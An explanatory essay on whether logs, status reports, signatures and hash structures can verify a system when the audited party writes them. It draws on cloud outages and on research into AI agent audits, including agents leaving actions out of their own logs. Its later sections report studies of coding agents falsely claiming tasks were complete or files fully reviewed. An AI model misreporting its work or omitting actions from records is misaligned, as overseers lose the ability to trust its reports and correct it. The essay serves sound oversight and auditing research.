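# Whether audit artifacts can verify a system's state when the audited party controls them

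## What an artifact has to establish, and the tools used to protect it

An audit artifact is any report, log, receipt, certificate or proof offered as evidence about a system. Auditors, regulators, customers and monitoring programs rely on artifacts because they can rarely watch a system directly, and the artifacts very often come from the people or software under examination. For example, a company keeps the books its auditor reads, and a server writes the log an investigator opens after a break-in. The audited party, meaning the system together with whoever runs it and can change its records, could often have produced the same artifact whatever the truth was. Under one strict proposed rule, an artifact verifies a claim only if nobody except the checker, or a trusted component that the audited party can neither alter nor impersonate, could have made the artifact.

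A status report can be wrong even when nobody is dishonest, as an accident at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, showed. On 28 February 2017 an engineer was investigating a slow billing process in S3, the AWS storage service, in its Northern Virginia region. At 9:37 a.m. the engineer entered one input to a command incorrectly and removed more servers than intended. S3 stopped serving requests in the region, and many websites that stored files there failed too. AWS runs a public Service Health Dashboard, a web page with a status mark for each service, and the technology news site GeekWire reported that day that the dashboard showed no outages. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption* attributes this to the console staff use to edit the dashboard, which depended on S3. Nobody could change the marks until 11:37, two hours after the command. The page stayed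 up, and staff announced the outage through a banner at the top of it and on Twitter.

This case involves four distinct things. The state is what is actually the case in the system at a given time (S3 was failing). The record of the state is, in this case, a mark on a web page. The writer of the record is the AWS staff working through their console. The checker is the person or program that has to decide whether a claim about the system is true, such as a customer with a broken website who wants to know whether the fault lies in her own code. On an ordinary day, the customer has no reason to distinguish the mark from the state. That morning, the state changed but the staff could not update the mark, because updating it depended on the part that had broken.

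AWS changed the console to run across several regions, but later outages still delayed dashboard updates. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon Kinesis Event in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1) Region* (2020) describes an outage that also hit the login service used by the tool for posting to the dashboard. A backup tool with few dependencies worked as designed, but staff had little practice with it and posted late. A year later, AWS (2021) reported that congestion on its internal network had kept the dashboard tooling from switching properly to its standby region, and updates were going out only by 8:22, some fifty minutes after the trouble began. AWS had strong commercial reasons to find such dependencies in advance, yet it kept meeting new ones, which suggests that it is hard to be sure a record is independent of the system it describes.

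Moving a record off the audited party's infrastructure gives it some protection by changing what can break it, but that party still decides what the record contains. Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for other firms' websites, hosted its status page entirely outside its own infrastructure. When its network failed in November 2025, the status page happened to go down too, and some engineers took this as a sign that an attacker was targeting both (Prince, 2025, *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*). An oversized configuration file had actually caused the network failure. Cloudflare (2026) has since rebuilt the page, with a notification system that also runs independently of its infrastructure.

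### Six questions to ask of any artifact

An artifact can mislead in several ways, and a safeguard against one often doesn't protect against another. A checker can divide them into six questions, each covering a different kind of failure.

1. Who wrote it? A letter on a bank's letterhead confirms a balance, but the bank's customer typed it.
2. Has it changed since? An operator deletes one line from a log the night before an inspector copies the file.
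3. Was it true when written? During Cloudflare's 2025 outage an older version of its software gave every visitor a "bot score" of zero, human or not.
4. Does it leave anything out? In the 2020 outage AWS's monitoring service failed to process most of the measurements that reached it, and gaps remained in customers' data.
5. Is it current? The S3 dashboard still carried marks from before the failure.
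6. Does it concern the system actually in use? A monitor pings one address, gets an answer and records the service as healthy while people with the phone app cannot connect.

The S3 dashboard failed on freshness, the property that an artifact describes the system now and is not a replay of an earlier description. Its marks had presumably been right when staff last set them, and nobody tampered with them afterwards, but they were out of date. Freshness therefore needs its own check, separate from the check for truth.

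Coverage of a reported fault at the social network Bluesky shows how easily readers mix up these failures. *Bluesky Down?* (International Business Times Australia, 2026) reports that Downdetector, which counts user complaints, logged 362 in an hour, 13 times the normal rate and mostly about the app, while Bluesky's status page listed every component as operational. The article explains that automated monitors test particular addresses and can miss a fault that hits only some users. That may be what happened, but the company had given no cause, and one account said the official page showed degraded performance. The article also presents two independent trackers that had found nothing wrong as further disagreement, but their last checks were at 10:59 and 13:49 UTC and complaints began to climb at about 16:09, so the readings were stale and didn't contradict the complaints.

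When an artifact omits data, the checker cannot always tell. In the 2020 outage, AWS's alarms switched to a state labelled "insufficient data", so a customer at least knew that something was missing. After the 2021 outage, AWS could say only that a small amount of monitoring data had not been captured and might be missing from some metrics. Completeness means that every event of the relevant kind was recorded, and a reader who has only the record usually cannot test for it.

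*Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007), a reference text for writers of internet standards, defines data integrity as the property that data has not undergone unauthorised or accidental change, destruction or loss. It distinguishes this from "correctness integrity", which concerns whether the underlying information is accurate, and "source integrity", which concerns whether the source deserves trust. In everyday use, "integrity" can mean all three. The narrow sense, data integrity, is the useful one. A record has it if the record has not changed since someone wrote it, even if it was false when written.

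### Faulty writers and dishonest ones

AWS and Cloudflare wanted their records to be right, so their remedies were a second region, a backup tool, training for the staff who use it, and a local store that keeps three hours of measurements in case the main service fails. These remedies don't protect against a writer who wants the record to be wrong, because a better posting tool posts false statements just as reliably as true ones.

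A checksum on its own protects data only against accidental error. It is a value computed from the data and stored or sent with it, so that a later reader can repeat the computation and compare the results. The simplest checksum is a single parity bit, which records whether the number of ones in the data is odd or even. It catches any odd number of flipped bits but, as Shirey notes, misses any even number. Where engineers expect accidental damage, they use much better checksums, such as the cyclic redundancy check. But someone who deliberately edits the data can defeat any of these by computing a new checksum to match. Shirey's solution is to use a cryptographically strong function and protect its result with a key.

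That cure is harder to apply to audits because Shirey assumes an attacker on the wire between an honest sender and an honest receiver, whereas in an audit the sender may be the suspect. A key that the sender holds protects against the wiretapper but not against the sender. The protection offered by each tool below therefore depends heavily on who holds the secret or who kept the earlier copy.

### Hashes, authentication codes and signatures

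Five tools appear in nearly every scheme for protecting records, but none of them lets a checker determine whether a record was true when it was written.

A hash function takes a file of any length and computes a short, fixed-length string called a hash or digest. The same file always gives the same hash. With a good cryptographic hash function, changing one comma gives an unrelated hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same hash. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Computing a hash requires no secret, so anyone with the file can do it.

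A hash lets a checker detect changes to a file only if the checker obtained the hash earlier or by a route that the audited party does not control. An inspector who notes a log's hash on Monday can tell on Friday whether the file has changed. If the file and hash arrive together on Friday, a match shows little more than that the file was not corrupted in transfer. A writer can link log entries in sequence by hashing each one together with the previous entry's hash, but the same condition applies. Hashes also help show whether an artifact concerns the system in use, because a checker can compare the hash of the program a laboratory examined with that of the program on the working machine. But if the audited party computes the second hash, the checker still has to rely on that party's word. Hardware attestation is meant to give the computation to a component outside the audited party's control.

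A message authentication code, or MAC, adds a secret key, in practice a long random number, that the sender and receiver share. The sender puts the message and the key through a function and attaches the result, called a tag. The receiver repeats the computation and compares the results. According to the encyclopedia article *Message authentication code*, a bare digest is a much weaker check on integrity because it involves no key. A matching tag shows the receiver who wrote the message and that it has not changed. It can't prove this to anyone else, because the receiver also has the key and could have made the tag. If the audited party holds the key that protects its own log, it can rewrite an entry and quickly compute a new tag.

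Digital signatures remove the need to share a secret key. Each signer has a private key, which they keep secret, and a public key, which they give out. In the *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023) from NIST, the US standards agency, signing usually begins with a hash of the message, which the signer's software combines with the private key to produce the signature. The verifier hashes the message again and uses the public key to check the signature against that hash. Because anyone can make this check but only the holder of the private key can sign, the recipient can show a signed message to a third party as evidence of where it came from. NIST's overview page, *Digital Signatures*, lists only two assurances: that the claimed signatory signed the information, and that nobody modified it afterwards.

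Digital signatures show who wrote an artifact and whether it has changed, provided that the private key is secret and the verifier knows whose public key it is. To identify the key's owner, verifiers commonly rely on a certificate, in which a certification authority vouches that a given key belongs to a given name. The certificate is useless to a verifier who has no reason to trust the authority. Future quantum computers also threaten the older signature schemes, and in August 2024 the US government approved two further standards designed to resist them. Anyone keeping an archive that must remain verifiable for decades needs to take this threat into account.

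People tend to infer more from a signature than it proves. Shirey observes that a signature on a piece of software may imply a claim by the signer, such as that the software passed a certain test. But verifying the signature checks only the bytes, so the reader must still take the signer's word that anyone ran the test. Signing each entry of a log also doesn't protect the log as a whole, since an operator can remove one of a hundred signed entries and the other ninety-nine signatures will still be valid.

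### Merkle trees and nonces

A Merkle tree ties a large set of records to one short value. For eight records, the writer hashes each one, then joins the hashes in neighbouring pairs and hashes each pair, which gives four. Repeating this step gives two hashes and then one, called the root. If anyone alters, removes or reorders a record, the root changes, so a single signature on the root covers all eight.

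A checker needs only a few hashes to confirm that one record belongs to the set. For record 3, the writer supplies three: the hash of record 4, the combined hash of records 1 and 2, and the combined hash of records 5 to 8. The checker hashes record 3, joins the result with the hash of record 4, and hashes again. It repeats this with the other two hashes in turn, then checks whether the final result equals the root. For a set of n records, the proof takes about log₂ n hashes, so a set of a million needs about twenty.

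The tree reveals later changes if the checker kept the earlier root, and it can also expose some omissions. A customer who made a payment can ask for proof that the payment is in the set, and a writer who left it out cannot supply one. But if nobody else knows about an event, the writer can drop it before building the tree. Nobody will know to ask for proof, and the root will still be valid.

A signed message, as Shirey points out, may have originated at any time in the past. An audited party could therefore answer today's inquiry with last month's clean report, and the signature would still be valid. A nonce, a value that a protocol uses only once, guards against this. The checker sends a nonce, and the other party must include it in what it signs or authenticates. An old answer fails because it contains the wrong value. If the checker chooses the nonce at random, nobody can prepare the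 answer in advance either.

A nonce can easily fail to meet that last condition. NIST's glossary page *nonce* collects the definitions in use, and several of them allow a timestamp or a simple counter. Such values do not repeat, but an audited party can guess them, compute valid answers ahead of time, and then switch to a different configuration before the questions arrive. One of the standards on the page describes a nonce as "not necessarily unpredictable". A checker who wants a fresh answer should explicitly ask for a random value.

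Even a random nonce shows only that an artifact was signed recently, not that its contents are current. Suppose a server holds its own signing key and receives a new nonce with a request for its current configuration. Its operator can add the nonce to last month's configuration file and sign both, which puts a new signature on an outdated description. To show that the description is also current, the nonce must reach a component that reads the configuration at that moment and signs the reading and the nonce with a key the operator cannot use.

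## The argument that the checker needs evidence the audited party could not have made

Under the strict rule, an artifact counts as verification only if it came from the checker or from a trusted layer (a component outside the audited party's control). Anything the audited party could have written itself has no weight, however careful its record-keeping.

An early version of this argument comes from arms control. Engineers at Sandia National Laboratories, a US weapons laboratory, spent nearly two decades on data systems that would let one country check whether another was keeping a treaty, with each side assuming the other was deceitful. *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* (1988) describes their solution, which combines two or more authentication channels so that each party has to trust only the part it contributed. Nobody can forge data undetectably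 unless all the parties collude. This goes beyond requiring evidence that the audited party could not have made, because the monitoring country can't forge the data either and so can use it to convince third parties.

A recent version of this argument concerns AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses actions, such as sending an email, and other software carries them out. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) argues that customers must be able to verify a vendor's evidence with an independent tool on machines the vendor does not run. That protects customers from a rigged verifier, but the vendor's service still writes the records. The paper concedes that an operator with access to both the database and the signing key could rewrite the history and sign it again. Only someone who had kept an earlier export could detect the change.

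### Two histories that leave the same records

Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, put the rule in a form they can prove. In their example, a firm whose agent summarises documents and emails them claims that "a person approves every external email". Nobody can check this claim as worded, so they rewrite it to specify the policy, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it, who writes each record, and the rule for reaching a verdict.

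The rewritten claim is that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March met a policy called P-7. P-7 requires each such email to fall within a grant, which is a permission that the firm's authorization server issues. The grant must name the recipient and the attachment's hash, and a person must have approved it before the agent sent the email. This claim is narrower than the firm's statement because it ignores emails without attachments and lets one approval cover a batch. The relevant records are the agent's own log, the authorization server's log of grants, and the delivery log of the mail gateway, which every external email has to pass through.

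A decision rule reads some or all of these records and returns "supported", "contradicted" or "undecidable". It is sound if it never returns "supported" when the claim is false and never returns "contradicted" when the claim is true.

The proof assumes that the audited party, here the agent and the team that runs it, may leave actions out of its records but never records an action it did not take. The audited party writes these records itself and may sign them. The proof also assumes that the gateway and the authorization server are independent writers that accurately record whatever passes through them, and that the audited party cannot alter or forge their records. If they log an approval under a signed-in account, the proof assumes that the account holder gave it.

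Suppose March could have gone in two ways that leave the same records for the rule to use, but the claim holds in one and fails in the other. The rule's verdict depends only on those records, so it must be the same in both cases. "Supported" and "contradicted" would each be wrong in one of them, so a sound rule must return "undecidable".

Two different histories can produce the same log. In one, the agent sends two emails, each with a valid grant, and logs both. In the other, it also sends a third email without a grant and leaves it out of the log. A reader can't tell from the log alone which history took place.

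The argument is older than AI agents. In *The Case for Byzantine Fault Detection*, Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel (2006) studied networks in which some machines may behave arbitrarily badly. They call a machine "detectably faulty" only if correct machines see it behave in a way that no correct machine could. A storage machine that falsely reports a full disk does not meet this definition, because a correct machine with a full disk would send the same report. *The Fault Detection Problem* formalizes this limit by dividing faults into four classes and showing that detection is possible for exactly two: sending messages that a correct machine would not send, and failing to send messages that a correct machine would.

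Zhao and colleagues derive three corollaries from their lemma. Under the one on coverage, a sound rule can never return "supported" if a violating action could always have taken place without changing the independent records the rule reads. A rule that reads only the audited party's records always meets this condition, because whatever the log contains, there could have been one more violation that the audited party left out.

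The authorization corollary covers policies that require a person to approve each action and its details, such as the recipient. If the independent records don't show that approval for some action, or omit one of the details, a sound rule again cannot return "supported", because the same records could have come from a history in which nobody approved anything. This matters for agents because they often record their own approvals.

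The last corollary distinguishes a log's integrity from its completeness. If a violation could have left the independent records unchanged, signatures and hash chains on the audited party's log do not help detect it, and neither does a checkpoint of that log held by an outsider. The checkpoint covers only the entries that the audited party submitted, so if the party never submits an action, the entries, signatures and checkpoint all stay the same.

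These conditions are necessary, but meeting them doesn't guarantee support. A gateway log, for instance, gives coverage only if no email can bypass the gateway.

### The March emails in five states of evidence

Zhao and colleagues wrote the email case as a teaching example and did not run an agent, so it illustrates how the verdicts work but provides no measurements. They label the states A to E.

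In State A the checker has only the configuration. The agent's list of tools allows it to email any domain, and there is an approval step. The checker cannot tell whether the March claim is true, because a configuration shows what the agent was able to do but does not record the emails it sent.

State B adds the records for one email, tx-19. The agent's log lists a grant for it. The authorization server's log shows that a user approved that grant at 10:02:11 for the same recipient and attachment hash. The gateway delivered the email at 10:02:15, and the hash it had computed itself matched. This email met P-7. The claim about March as a whole still lacks support until the checker matches every other delivery to a grant in the same way.

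State C concerns tx-23, an email sent with an attachment to a press address on 6 March. The agent's log lists no grant, but it records that a user clicked to confirm in the agent's chat interface. The gateway logged the delivery, and the server's grant log, which is complete for the relevant period, contains no grant covering the email. The verdict is that the March claim is contradicted. The user may well have meant to send the email, but a confirmation in the agent's own interface is not a grant.

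In State D, the agent's log again lists no grant for tx-31, and a storage migration has destroyed the server's log for that hour. No surviving record contains a grant, but one may have existed, so the verdict for this email is undecidable and reporting a violation would be an error.

In State E the agent's log is signed and hash-chained, and it passes verification. It lists three external emails with attachments, but the gateway shows four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth through a path that isn't logged, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the account. The server has no grant for this email, but the verdict stays undecidable until another record, such as the gateway's note of which client program connected, shows who sent it.

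Only State C settles the claim about March, and one email is enough to settle it. If the records establish that an action took place, and a complete log of grants contains no grant covering it, the claim is false in every history consistent with those records. Supporting the claim requires evidence about every action in the month, including actions nobody knows about.

This asymmetry gives the audited party a reason to lose records. If the storage migration had also destroyed the grants from 6 March, tx-23 would have been undecidable and nothing would have contradicted the claim. Zhao and colleagues advise auditors to report a lost log as a separate finding. Haeberlen and colleagues go further. In their system, if a machine doesn't answer a request for part of its log, the correct machines mark it as suspected until it does. An auditor could likewise count a missing record against the party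 that had the duty to keep it.

The verdicts also depend on where the checker draws the boundary of the audited party. In the example, the firm's identity team exports the log of grants and its IT department exports the delivery log. A manager checking on the team that runs the agent can reasonably treat both logs as independent, but a regulator who suspects the firm cannot, because the firm could alter all three logs. For the regulator, the coverage corollary applies to the whole file, and the claim would remain undecidable even if the three logs agreed.

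### Records that lack what the policy needs

A badly designed log can be as unhelpful as a lost one. In *Auditable Agents*, the source of the email scenario, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prove that if a policy depends on a field that no relevant record contains, nobody can decide from the record whether the agent complied, however many events the log lists. A September 2026 draft on agent identity from a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet standards, sets out seven minimum fields for audit records. As Zhao and colleagues point out, these include the action requested but not its arguments. A log that kept to this minimum would show that the agent sent an email but not the recipient, so nobody could check it against P-7.

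The *Auditable Agents* framework divides a full verdict into five parts, each of which requires a property of the record: what the agent did (action recoverability), in what context (lifecycle coverage), whether it complied (policy checkability), who was responsible (responsibility attribution), and how well the record is protected (evidence integrity). For example, a log that records a database call but not the query fails on action recoverability, because nobody can reconstruct what the agent asked for. A log that records an email but not the blocked attempt before it fails on lifecycle coverage, because the reader can't tell whether the email was ordinary or a retry that got around a refusal.

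Some of the framework's measures need facts that are not in the record. The action coverage rate is the number of relevant actions in the record divided by the number that took place. An auditor who has only the log can count the recorded actions but not the missing ones, so a log with half the actions missing looks the same as a complete one. Nian and colleagues acknowledge a similar difficulty with phases of a run, which they leave as an open problem. A missing approval phase could mean that there was no approval or that nobody recorded it.

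Their integrity scale has four levels: no protection, append-only, hash-chained and signed. An operator who signs its own log can reach the top level, but the log still can't establish that the operator left nothing out. The scale measures resistance to changes made after the protection begins, so signing an old log today doesn't show whether it was edited yesterday.

Aegis, a tool from the same team as the framework, intercepts an agent's actions before they run and writes signed, hash-chained records. It added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds. This is decent evidence that delay is no excuse for poor records, although the team was testing its own tool. But if the operator runs Aegis and holds its key, the records still come from the audited party.

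### How far a clean record should move the checker

A checker often has to act without certainty, and a likelihood ratio then says more than a three-way verdict. It compares how probable the artifact is if the claim is true with how probable it is if the claim is false:

P(artifact | claim true) / P(artifact | claim false)

To update her odds on a claim, the checker multiplies them by the ratio of the evidence's probability if the claim is true to its probability if the claim is false. Suppose she starts at 4:1 in favour of the claim that the agent followed the policy, a probability of 80%. The agent then gives her a clean log, which it would have produced whether or not it had broken the policy. Both probabilities are 1, so the ratio is 1 and her odds stay at 4:1.

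Suppose she gets a clean record from an outside gateway that had a 95% chance of showing a violation if one had occurred. Assuming no false alarms, the record is certain to be clean if the claim is true and has a 5% chance of being clean if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 1/0.05, or 20, which raises the odds to 80:1, a probability of nearly 99%.

The 95% detection rate has to hold against someone who is trying to avoid detection. If half the violators sent their emails by a route that bypasses the gateway, the gateway would catch only 47.5% of violations. The record would then be clean 52.5% of the time when the claim was false. The ratio would fall to about 1.9, and the odds would rise only to 7.6:1. A detection rate measured on accidental faults can make an outside record look much stronger than it is.

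The likelihood ratio and the two-histories lemma can lead to different conclusions, because the lemma covers only what is possible, while the ratio reflects how likely it is. By the lemma, even the 95% gateway leaves the claim undecidable, since it could have missed a violation. The lemma also proves that a log written by the audited party can't settle the question, but such a log may still be weak evidence. If a third of violators wouldn't bother to clean up their logs, a clean log has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and raises the checker's odds of compliance from 4:1 to 6:1. The ratio depends on how easy it is to hide a violation, and an agent that writes its own log may only need to leave out a line.

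Reading the log carefully adds little evidence. *Hearsay* (2026), a study of logs written by the software that runs AI agents, had twenty annotators read altered and unaltered copies of 115 records, with three annotators per copy. Each altered copy had one change. The majority judged 37% of the altered copies and 10% of the unaltered ones to be altered. A judgment of "unaltered" from such a panel therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.90/0.63, or about 1.4. If the checker starts with odds of 4:1 that the record is unaltered, that judgment raises them to 5.7:1.

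Automated checks of a record's form can do even less. In *Record Sufficiency*, Brandes (2026) made 164 single-defect variants of three invented decision records and ran them through schema validation, which checks that the required fields are present and in the right format. The validation rejected every variant with a required field deleted and accepted all the others. Brandes also defines a fuller set of four mechanical checks, but a false record can pass all of them. A pass therefore does little to distinguish a true record from a carefully written false one. Brandes cites a survey of 100 practitioners by Chappidi et al. in which some respondents described colleagues adjusting or falsifying records.

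A checker can multiply the ratios of several artifacts only if the artifacts' errors are independent. Three reports drawn from one log provide no more evidence than the log itself. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) applies a formula from survey sampling to a similar problem, auditors who share blind spots. If the errors of n auditors have a correlation of ρ, together they are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent auditors. The paper cites a finding that nine AI judges from seven model families were equivalent to only about two independent judges, which implies a correlation of about 0.44. Those judges were scoring generated text, so the figure for audits may differ.

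### Where the strict rule goes wrong

The strict rule excludes some good evidence, including some in the email case. In State E, the gateway could not show who sent the fourth email, because people could also use the agent's account. In State C, an entry in the agent's own log ties tx-23 to the agent. The contradiction therefore depends partly on an artifact that the audited party wrote, and it is sound only because Zhao and colleagues assume that the audited party never records an action it did not take.

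That assumption is too generous in general, since a firm might well invent a safety test it never ran. It is much safer for entries that damage the party that wrote them. Lawyers call such a statement an admission against interest, and it is credible because people seldom confess falsely to something that will harm them. The network design in *The Case for Byzantine Fault Detection* relies on a technical counterpart, the "signed confession". Each machine signs and publishes hashes of its log as it runs. If it later hands over a signed log that does not match an earlier hash, the two signatures together prove the fault, because a correct machine never produces such a pair. Human admissions are less reliable, because a firm may confess to a missing approval to keep an auditor from looking for something worse.

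Mathematical proofs are another exception. Suppose an audited party claims that 8,051 is not prime and offers 83 × 97 as evidence. The checker can multiply the factors and needn't care who found them, because no such factors would exist if the claim were false. A Merkle proof that a payment is in a set of records also comes from the party that built the Merkle tree, and proofs of computation apply the same idea to showing that a program ran correctly.

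Evidence can also meet the rule and still mislead. A checker's own measurement meets it, but the system may behave differently under test, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did when their software detected emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. A measurement can also mislead when nobody is cheating. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a verification company that took 4,734 readings of 3,413 public web addresses. It had to exclude 82 addresses because the readings might have been partial, and 74 of these had returned exactly 8,388,608 bytes, the most its instrument would read. The hash of such a reading is correct, and the company could have had it signed and witnessed, but it may cover only the first part of a longer file.

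Ghanem and Al-Bander grade evidence from 0 to 3 by the strongest adversary it can withstand. The agent's own account gets 0, ordinary provider logs get 1, logs whose hashes an outsider has witnessed get 2, and records made inside software attested by trusted hardware get 3. The company's partial readings could have received a 3, so Ghanem and Al-Bander also require each important record to include a separate statement of whether the observation finished, what it was drawn from and what it left out. They add that even grade 3 gives no protection if someone compromises the attesting hardware.

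Test scores can have the same weakness. Zhao and colleagues examined their own benchmark for tools that spot AI agents with more privileges than they need. One set of security rules scored 0.961 out of 1 on data from one source, but a rule that looked only at the order of items in the configurations scored 1.000 on the same data. A high score there reflects how somebody assembled the data, so a checker would see it whether or not the tool could find excess privileges in a real deployment.

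### Hard to produce when the claim is false

A more exact condition, which accounts for both the exceptions and the failures, is that the artifact must be hard to produce when the claim is false. In terms of the likelihood ratio, the denominator, which is the probability of seeing the artifact if the claim is false, must be small even when the audited party does its best to raise it. Producing the artifact can be impossible, as with nontrivial factors of a prime number, or infeasible, as with forging a signature without the key. It can also be against the audited party's interest, as with a confession, or improbable, as with a clean record from a gateway that catches most violations.

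Who wrote an artifact still matters under this condition, because it largely determines how hard a false one is to produce. If the audited party can type whatever it likes, a false status report takes no effort, and the strict rule gives the right answer. To make tx-19 look approved when nobody had approved it, somebody would have had to put a false grant into the authorization server's log, which another team keeps. Whether that is hard depends on who that team answers to, so the manager and the regulator can reach different verdicts from the same file.

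To be useful, an artifact must also be one that an honest party can readily produce. If most honest firms don't keep a certain record, its absence is weak evidence that a firm is dishonest, and a checker who demands it will fail honest and dishonest firms alike.

Whether an artifact meets the condition depends on the claim it is meant to support. A laboratory reading from a Volkswagen diesel was good evidence of what the car emitted in the laboratory, but a car that broke the emissions limit on the road could produce the same reading. Before relying on an artifact, the checker should write down the claim she needs to establish and ask what the audited party would have had to do to produce the same artifact if that claim were false.

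## Status reports: what a system says about itself

A status report is a system's own statement of its condition or of what it has done. Software first checks something, and then a program or a person turns the result into a statement such as "healthy" or "done". The report can misrepresent the system's state if the check tests something other than what the reader cares about, or if the statement goes beyond what the check established.

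### Health checks and gray failure

Large online services monitor their components with health checks. Every few seconds, a monitor sends each component a small request, often to an address used only for health checks. If a reply arrives in time, the monitor marks the component as healthy. After several failures in a row, it marks the component as down, and other software sends the work elsewhere. Health checks catch a crashed machine, because it can't reply, but they can miss one that is only partly broken. A server with a failing disk may answer every health check from memory while customers who need a file from that disk wait until their requests time out.

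Huang, Guo and colleagues named these partial faults in *Gray Failure* (2017). They argue from experience with production cloud systems that major cloud breakdowns tend to come from gray failures rather than clean crashes. They call the key feature differential observability, meaning that a system's failure detectors may register nothing wrong while the applications that depend on it are in trouble. The examples in muratbuffalo's *Paper review. Gray Failure* (2019) include random packet loss, memory leaks and unreliable reads and writes. A component with any of these faults can still answer a simple request most of the time. Cloud providers keep spare components, but a spare takes over only after something detects the failure, so a false "healthy" report also delays the repair.

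Sometimes the component works and the fault lies between it and its users. The Paper Trail's *Gray Failures* (2020) describes probes that succeed inside a datacenter while users spend an hour trying to get requests through an overloaded firewall. The monitor's "healthy" reports accurately describe what the probes encountered, but a reader would be wrong to take them as describing the service that users get.

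Huang and colleagues recommend narrowing the gap between what different components count as a failure. Huang later presented Panorama, a system that analyses a service's source code and makes its components observe one another, so that a component whose requests fail can report the component that failed to handle them. The problem has persisted, and *Gray Failure* (Li and Huang, 2024) was still presenting case studies from Microsoft's Azure cloud seven years after the original paper. Taking evidence from whoever suffers the fault is a good principle for an outside checker too. But the operator runs all of Panorama's observers, so they are little help to a customer who suspects the operator of hiding outages.

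### How an agent's report parts from the state

When an AI coding agent finishes a task, its language model usually writes a report for the developer. The model generates the report from the conversation so far, including the output of the commands the agent ran. Nothing in that process ensures that the report matches the output. A developer who returns later may read only the report, and another agent that resumes the work may have little other information.

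Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, examined agents' reports on their work in SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents. In one conversation, the agent ran Biome, a program that checks code for errors and bad formatting, and kept only the output lines containing the word "Checked". The one remaining line showed that Biome had checked 236 files and applied no fixes. The agent used this line as a proxy for a clean result and reported "All clean". But Biome can print that summary even when it has found problems, and a later check found a formatting error.

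Another agent sent a fix to a production service, checked it too early, and reported that the service was "deployed and healthy". The healthy result was real, but it came from the previous version. Later checks found that the old process was still running and the new build had not yet started.

Agents also infer that a task succeeded because they completed one step of it. One agent rebuilt a plugin that had been hanging at startup and tested it with a mock client, a simple stand-in for the program the plugin had to work with. The test finished in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that the plugin would start normally. When the user tried it with the real program, it hung again.

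In the simplest case, the agent had the right answer and misstated it. It created four to-do files in a directory that already held six, then reported that the number of pending items had risen from 6 to 14, although a directory listing in its own records showed 10.

These agents had all done real work before they reported. They had run Biome, sent the fix, rebuilt the plugin and created the files. A reader who checked only for fabricated work would have found none and might therefore have accepted the false conclusion.

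### How often agents' reports are false

Yang and colleagues found the cases above by looking for reports that were already known to be wrong. They began with 1,221 passages that an earlier study had marked as inaccurate self-reporting, and kept claims that a user had challenged and the agent had then admitted were inaccurate or unsupported. They could classify 339 of these claims. Of the 339, 235 (69.3%) overstated success, most often by announcing that work was complete when a required part was missing. Another 45 misreported an observation, 42 gave a faulty technical explanation, and 28 credited evidence to the wrong source, object or version. (A few claims belong to more than one group.)

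The 69.3% is a share of admitted errors, so it doesn't measure how often reports are wrong. It also leaves out every error that no user challenged, and those may be the worse ones. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) found in *Babysitting AI Agents* that 73 experienced users considered the more severe failures harder to notice.

To estimate how common false claims are, Yang and colleagues drew a separate random sample of 500 sessions, which yielded 435 usable reports. One researcher compared each report with the earlier conversation and tool output, and another verified the result. They counted a claim as unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it was specific and went beyond what the records established. A missing test alone did not make a claim unfaithful. Of the 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 100 contained two or more. The true share in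 this sample could be higher because the researchers left some claims unresolved. The developers had all agreed to log their work in public repositories, so the rate may differ at companies with private code.

### Claims to have read everything

A claim about what an agent has read is easier to score, because software can search the tool output for lines from each file. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) uses this method in OverclaimBench, a set of five tasks, two with documents and three with code, in which an agent must review a collection of files. The researchers ran twelve models, usually 20 times per task, for a total of 1,140 runs. They made sure each collection fitted within every model's context window, the amount of text the model can take in at once. They did not break any tools or ask the agents to hide anything.

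The scoring was lenient because a file counted as touched if a single line unique to it appeared in the tool output. Agents still left at least one file untouched in 774 runs (67.9%). Another language model then compared the agents' final responses with the measured coverage. In 409 of the 774 incomplete runs (52.8%), the agent explicitly claimed a complete review, and in another 213 (27.5%) it did not disclose the gap. Smyth and colleagues call both groups misleading, a total of 80.4% of the incomplete runs. Only the first group made a false statement, so the rate of outright false claims is 52.8% of the incomplete runs, or 35.9% of all 1,140 runs.

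These figures limit how much a claim of complete review should raise the checker's confidence. Agents touched every file in 366 runs and falsely claimed a complete review in 409 others. Even if they claimed a complete review in all 366, at most 47% of such claims were correct. The claim's likelihood ratio, the measure from the previous section, was at most 1/0.528, or about 1.9.

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects Smyth and colleagues had planted in the files, compared with 32.4% for agents that touched every file. Requiring agents to share the work among helper agents improved coverage, but across the six models in that experiment, 83% to 100% of the reviews that remained incomplete were still misleading.

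OverclaimBench probably shows a higher rate of misreporting than everyday work would. The researchers chose large collections with scattered evidence partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce misreporting. They also developed the tasks mainly by testing Claude Opus, which may have biased the comparison between models. The results are strong evidence that agents misreport long, tedious reviews, but weaker evidence about short tasks.

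### Completion claims against records and effects

In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents the larger job of building, extending or improving other agents. They compared the builders' final reports with the recorded actions, the delivered files and the feedback the builders had received during development. They counted a report as unsupported only if those records contradicted it. Six of the 42 final reports on building a new agent were unsupported, as were 3 of the 19 on improving an existing one. In one of the six, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its finished program produced the required output for both trial cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run.

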